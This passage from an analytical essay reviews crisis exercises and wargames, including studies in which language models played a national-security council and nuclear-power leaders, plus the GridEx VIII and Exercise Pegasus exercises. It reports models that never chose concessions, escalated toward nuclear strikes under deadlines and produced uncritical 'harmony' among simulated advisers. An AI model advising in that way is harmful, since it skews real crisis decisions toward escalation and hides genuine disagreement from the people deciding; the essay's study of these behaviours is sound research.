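The third round came close to testing how much such evidence helps. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. Presumably the operators supplied some of the missing 20%, but Henley does not report what they changed, how long it took or whether the changes improved the plans. Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more during the experiment, which may have been sensible only with the better tools.

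### National-security experts and language models

An evaluator can judge whether a plan would work, but often can't mark a crisis decision as correct, because the options harm different people or carry different risks. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models on such a decision.

In the wargame, 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research played in 48 teams. Each team acted as the US National Security Council during a standoff near the Taiwan Strait between an American aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid a worsening crisis with China.

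In the first of two moves, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever they had advised, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. They then had to respond to a China that was trying either to escalate the conflict or to keep things as they were. Across both moves, the teams had 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to an invasion.

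Lamparth and colleagues gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked each model to write a discussion among an imaginary team of six and then choose that team's actions. Each model played 80 games.

The models' choices overlapped considerably with the experts'. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. A lack of significant difference is weak evidence of agreement, because 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences.

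In the first move, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were all more likely than the experts to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically, though not to let it operate fully by itself. In the second move, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase domestic weapons production, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to call up reserves or introduce a draft.

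The human experts and the simulated players differed more in their discussions than in their choices. The experts argued, while the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. A chief executive who asks one model to play a panel of five advisers may therefore get the same opinion from all five. The discussions improved from GPT-3.5 to the later models, and current models are far more capable, so a company would need to test its own model to know whether it has this weakness.

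The experts changed their advice according to how China behaved, but neither the AI weapon's accuracy nor its crew's training had a measurable effect on what they recommended. With roughly 24 teams on each side of these comparisons, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that leaders will use a reliability figure just because they are given one. The company's one-page briefing puts the 47% probability next to the cost of each option, which may help, but nobody has tested that layout.

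The researchers designed the game to have no best choice, so it cannot show whether the experts or the models decided better. They also asked the models to imitate a human team, so some differences may reflect poor imitation rather than what the models would recommend to a real president.

Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid making the crisis worse. It may have given most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. The people who write a crisis tool's instructions therefore make part of the decision in advance, probably without knowing it.

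### Nuclear crises with no human players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other or against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

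Eight of those options involved at least a minor concession. No model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when it was losing. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Deadlines seemed to change the models' behaviour greatly. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest level per game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of the six with one. In one game with a deadline, Claude misread GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness one turn before the deadline, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

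Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The model had originally chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. A game about a regime fighting for survival differs from an open-ended rivalry in more than its time limit, and with 12 games of one kind and nine of the other, it is hard to separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a fairly easy way to settle this.

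No people played in Payne's game, so the results cannot show that human leaders would have made concessions. The rates of nuclear use look very high when Payne compares them with the historical record, but real leaders face real deaths, and human players might also be more reckless in a game than in office. Payne overstates the finding of the earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues when he says that models were significantly more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression when they wrote out a discussion first, and only GPT-4o tended to be more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues do mention that early American military attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use.

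Developers have since released stronger models, so the three "personalities" Payne describes are probably out of date. His method is still useful to anyone who plans to ask a model for urgent advice. The distribution company could describe the same invented intrusion to its model twice, once with a decision due in ten minutes and once with no time limit. Some of the advice should change, because a shutdown that takes an hour is pointless if encryption starts in 20 minutes. But if the model recommends a shutdown only when the prompt mentions a deadline, and cannot identify any loss that the delay would cause, the company should not rely on the model at night. The company should also ask explicitly for options that accept a limited loss, such as closing one warehouse, in case the model leaves them out.

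### GridEx VIII

Utilities and governments mostly run exercises to find gaps in their plans. One of the largest is GridEx. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grid, holds it every two years through its information-sharing centre. According to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities, more than 370 organisations took part in the eighth exercise on 18 and 19 November 2025. That was 48% more than in 2023. Industry and government executives then met for an invitation-only tabletop exercise on 20 November.

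NERC published its lessons from the tabletop exercise on 2 March 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* describes a scenario in which drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, and large numbers of customers lost power. The participants got stuck on a legal question because government agencies had issued varying guidance on which technology a utility may use to detect drones and which laws apply.

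Stopping a drone is even harder, because American aviation rules treat drones like any other aircraft and rarely allow anyone to bring one down, a NERC vice president told Utility Dive, a trade publication. Utilities can monitor air traffic near their sites, but may deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC's main recommendation on drones was that the US and Canadian governments work with the industry to identify technology that utilities can legally use, and clarify what help the government would provide.

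This exercise shows that a problem can be found without scoring the participants. A better detector would give a utility more lead time, but that doesn't help if nobody at the site is allowed to act. Better judgement by the executives on the night would not have solved the problem either, because it needs a change in the rules or an agreement with someone who already has the authority. A counter-drone company, which has an interest in utilities buying equipment, told Utility Dive that a law signed in December 2025 gives state and local police more power to stop drones, which should make such agreements easier.

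The exercise also aimed to record what communications technology organisations have and where they need stronger backups, according to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. The planners used four levels: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. For the distribution company, these could be the office phone system, personal mobiles, a messaging app on a separate network, and a taxi to the operating officer's house. A company can test all four in an evening, and would learn more from that than from asking executives whether they are easy to reach.

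Neither Utility Dive's account of the lessons from GridEx VIII nor the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's report mentions AI alerts. More organisations are taking part, but that does not show that they have become better at responding.

### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's largest pandemic exercise, took place in the same autumn. It involved every government department, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the local groups that coordinate emergency services. Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records, gives the main dates as 18 September, 9 October and 30 October. They covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and attempts to limit its effects.

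The three weeks between these days make Pegasus a poor test of quick decisions. It was better suited to checking whether thousands of people in different organisations could work from the same information. Failure to do so was a serious weakness in the early weeks of Covid-19. UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a written statement from that November, confirmed that live play had ended and that ministers would publish the findings. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in January 2026 that the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for that summer.

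The UK government published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* in 2026, before the full report on Pegasus was out. The strategy draws on early findings and says the full report will be published in winter 2026. It also commits the government to reviewing what data decision-makers will need and how quickly organisations can share it, according to the government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. This commitment may be a lesson from Pegasus, but it could just as easily have come from the Covid-19 inquiry, which also informed the strategy.

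The ministers' statements describe who took part and which phases they practised, but not whether anyone received an AI alert or how long any decision took. If the full report includes the times when information reached ministers and when they decided, and not only a list of lessons, other researchers could compare those times with the ones from the next exercise.

### Which human contributions an exercise has tested

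People who want to keep humans in charge of crisis decisions usually argue that a person may notice something the model was not given, choose between harms, question the task itself, and take responsibility for the result. These claims are plausible, but exercises have tested some much more than others.

| Claimed contribution | Closest exercise | What the organisers measured | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
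| Noticing what the model was not given | Third DASH experiment | Speed and viability of plans, but not what operators corrected | Asserted |
| Choosing between harms | US–China wargame | How often experts and models chose each action | Difference tested, quality not tested |
| Questioning the task | US–China wargame and the Turing Institute exercise | Disagreement in discussion, with no score for being right | Observed, but not scored |
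| Answering for the result | None | Nothing | Asserted |

The strongest support for the first claim comes from real work. Korean doctors apparently sorted AI alerts by frailty and other things the software did not measure, and operators at an Italian energy company overrode a forecast that did not account for politics. An exercise could test the claim directly. The organisers would tell the crew that an airfield had closed, leave this out of the software's data, and count how many of the software's unusable plans the crew caught. They would also need some runs in which the software's data was complete, because a crew that rejected every plan would catch all the unusable ones.

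The wargame shows only that experts and models sometimes make different choices between harms. Many people would say that a person should make such choices even if a model would choose the same way, because those who bear the harm can hold a person to account. Exercise scores cannot settle this question of legitimacy, but exercises can check whether people choose consistently. If the head of warehousing would shut down the order system at a 40% chance of an intrusion on Monday but not at 60% on Thursday, with the same stakes, her company has reason to set a threshold beforehand.

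Questioning the task is the human contribution that is easiest to overestimate, because people remember the objections that proved right, such as Petrov's. The officials in the Turing Institute's exercise questioned the AI evidence closely, but the organisers had no correct answer to compare the officials' doubts with. To measure this skill, organisers could put a false assumption into some of the briefings. At the distribution company, they might tell teams that an intruder has taken over the purchasing account, when in fact its owner is working late on a stocktake. They could then count how many teams telephone the owner before discussing a shutdown, and how many waste time doubting correct briefings.

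The DASH results suggest that people may not do well at tests like these. Fewer than half of the people's plans were viable, although devising a workable plan under pressure had also once looked like a human strength.

Answering for the result means owing an explanation to the people harmed and being able to lose a job or a licence over it. This is not a skill in the same sense, so no exercise could show that people are better at it than software. To test whether this responsibility makes people decide more carefully or just more defensively, organisers could tell half of the teams that they will have to defend their decision in front of customers. Checking whether the responsibility is clear is simpler and needs no simulated crisis. The distribution company could ask six managers, separately, who would have to explain a shutdown to the pharmacies the next morning. If they name three different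 people, the company has found a gap in its plan.
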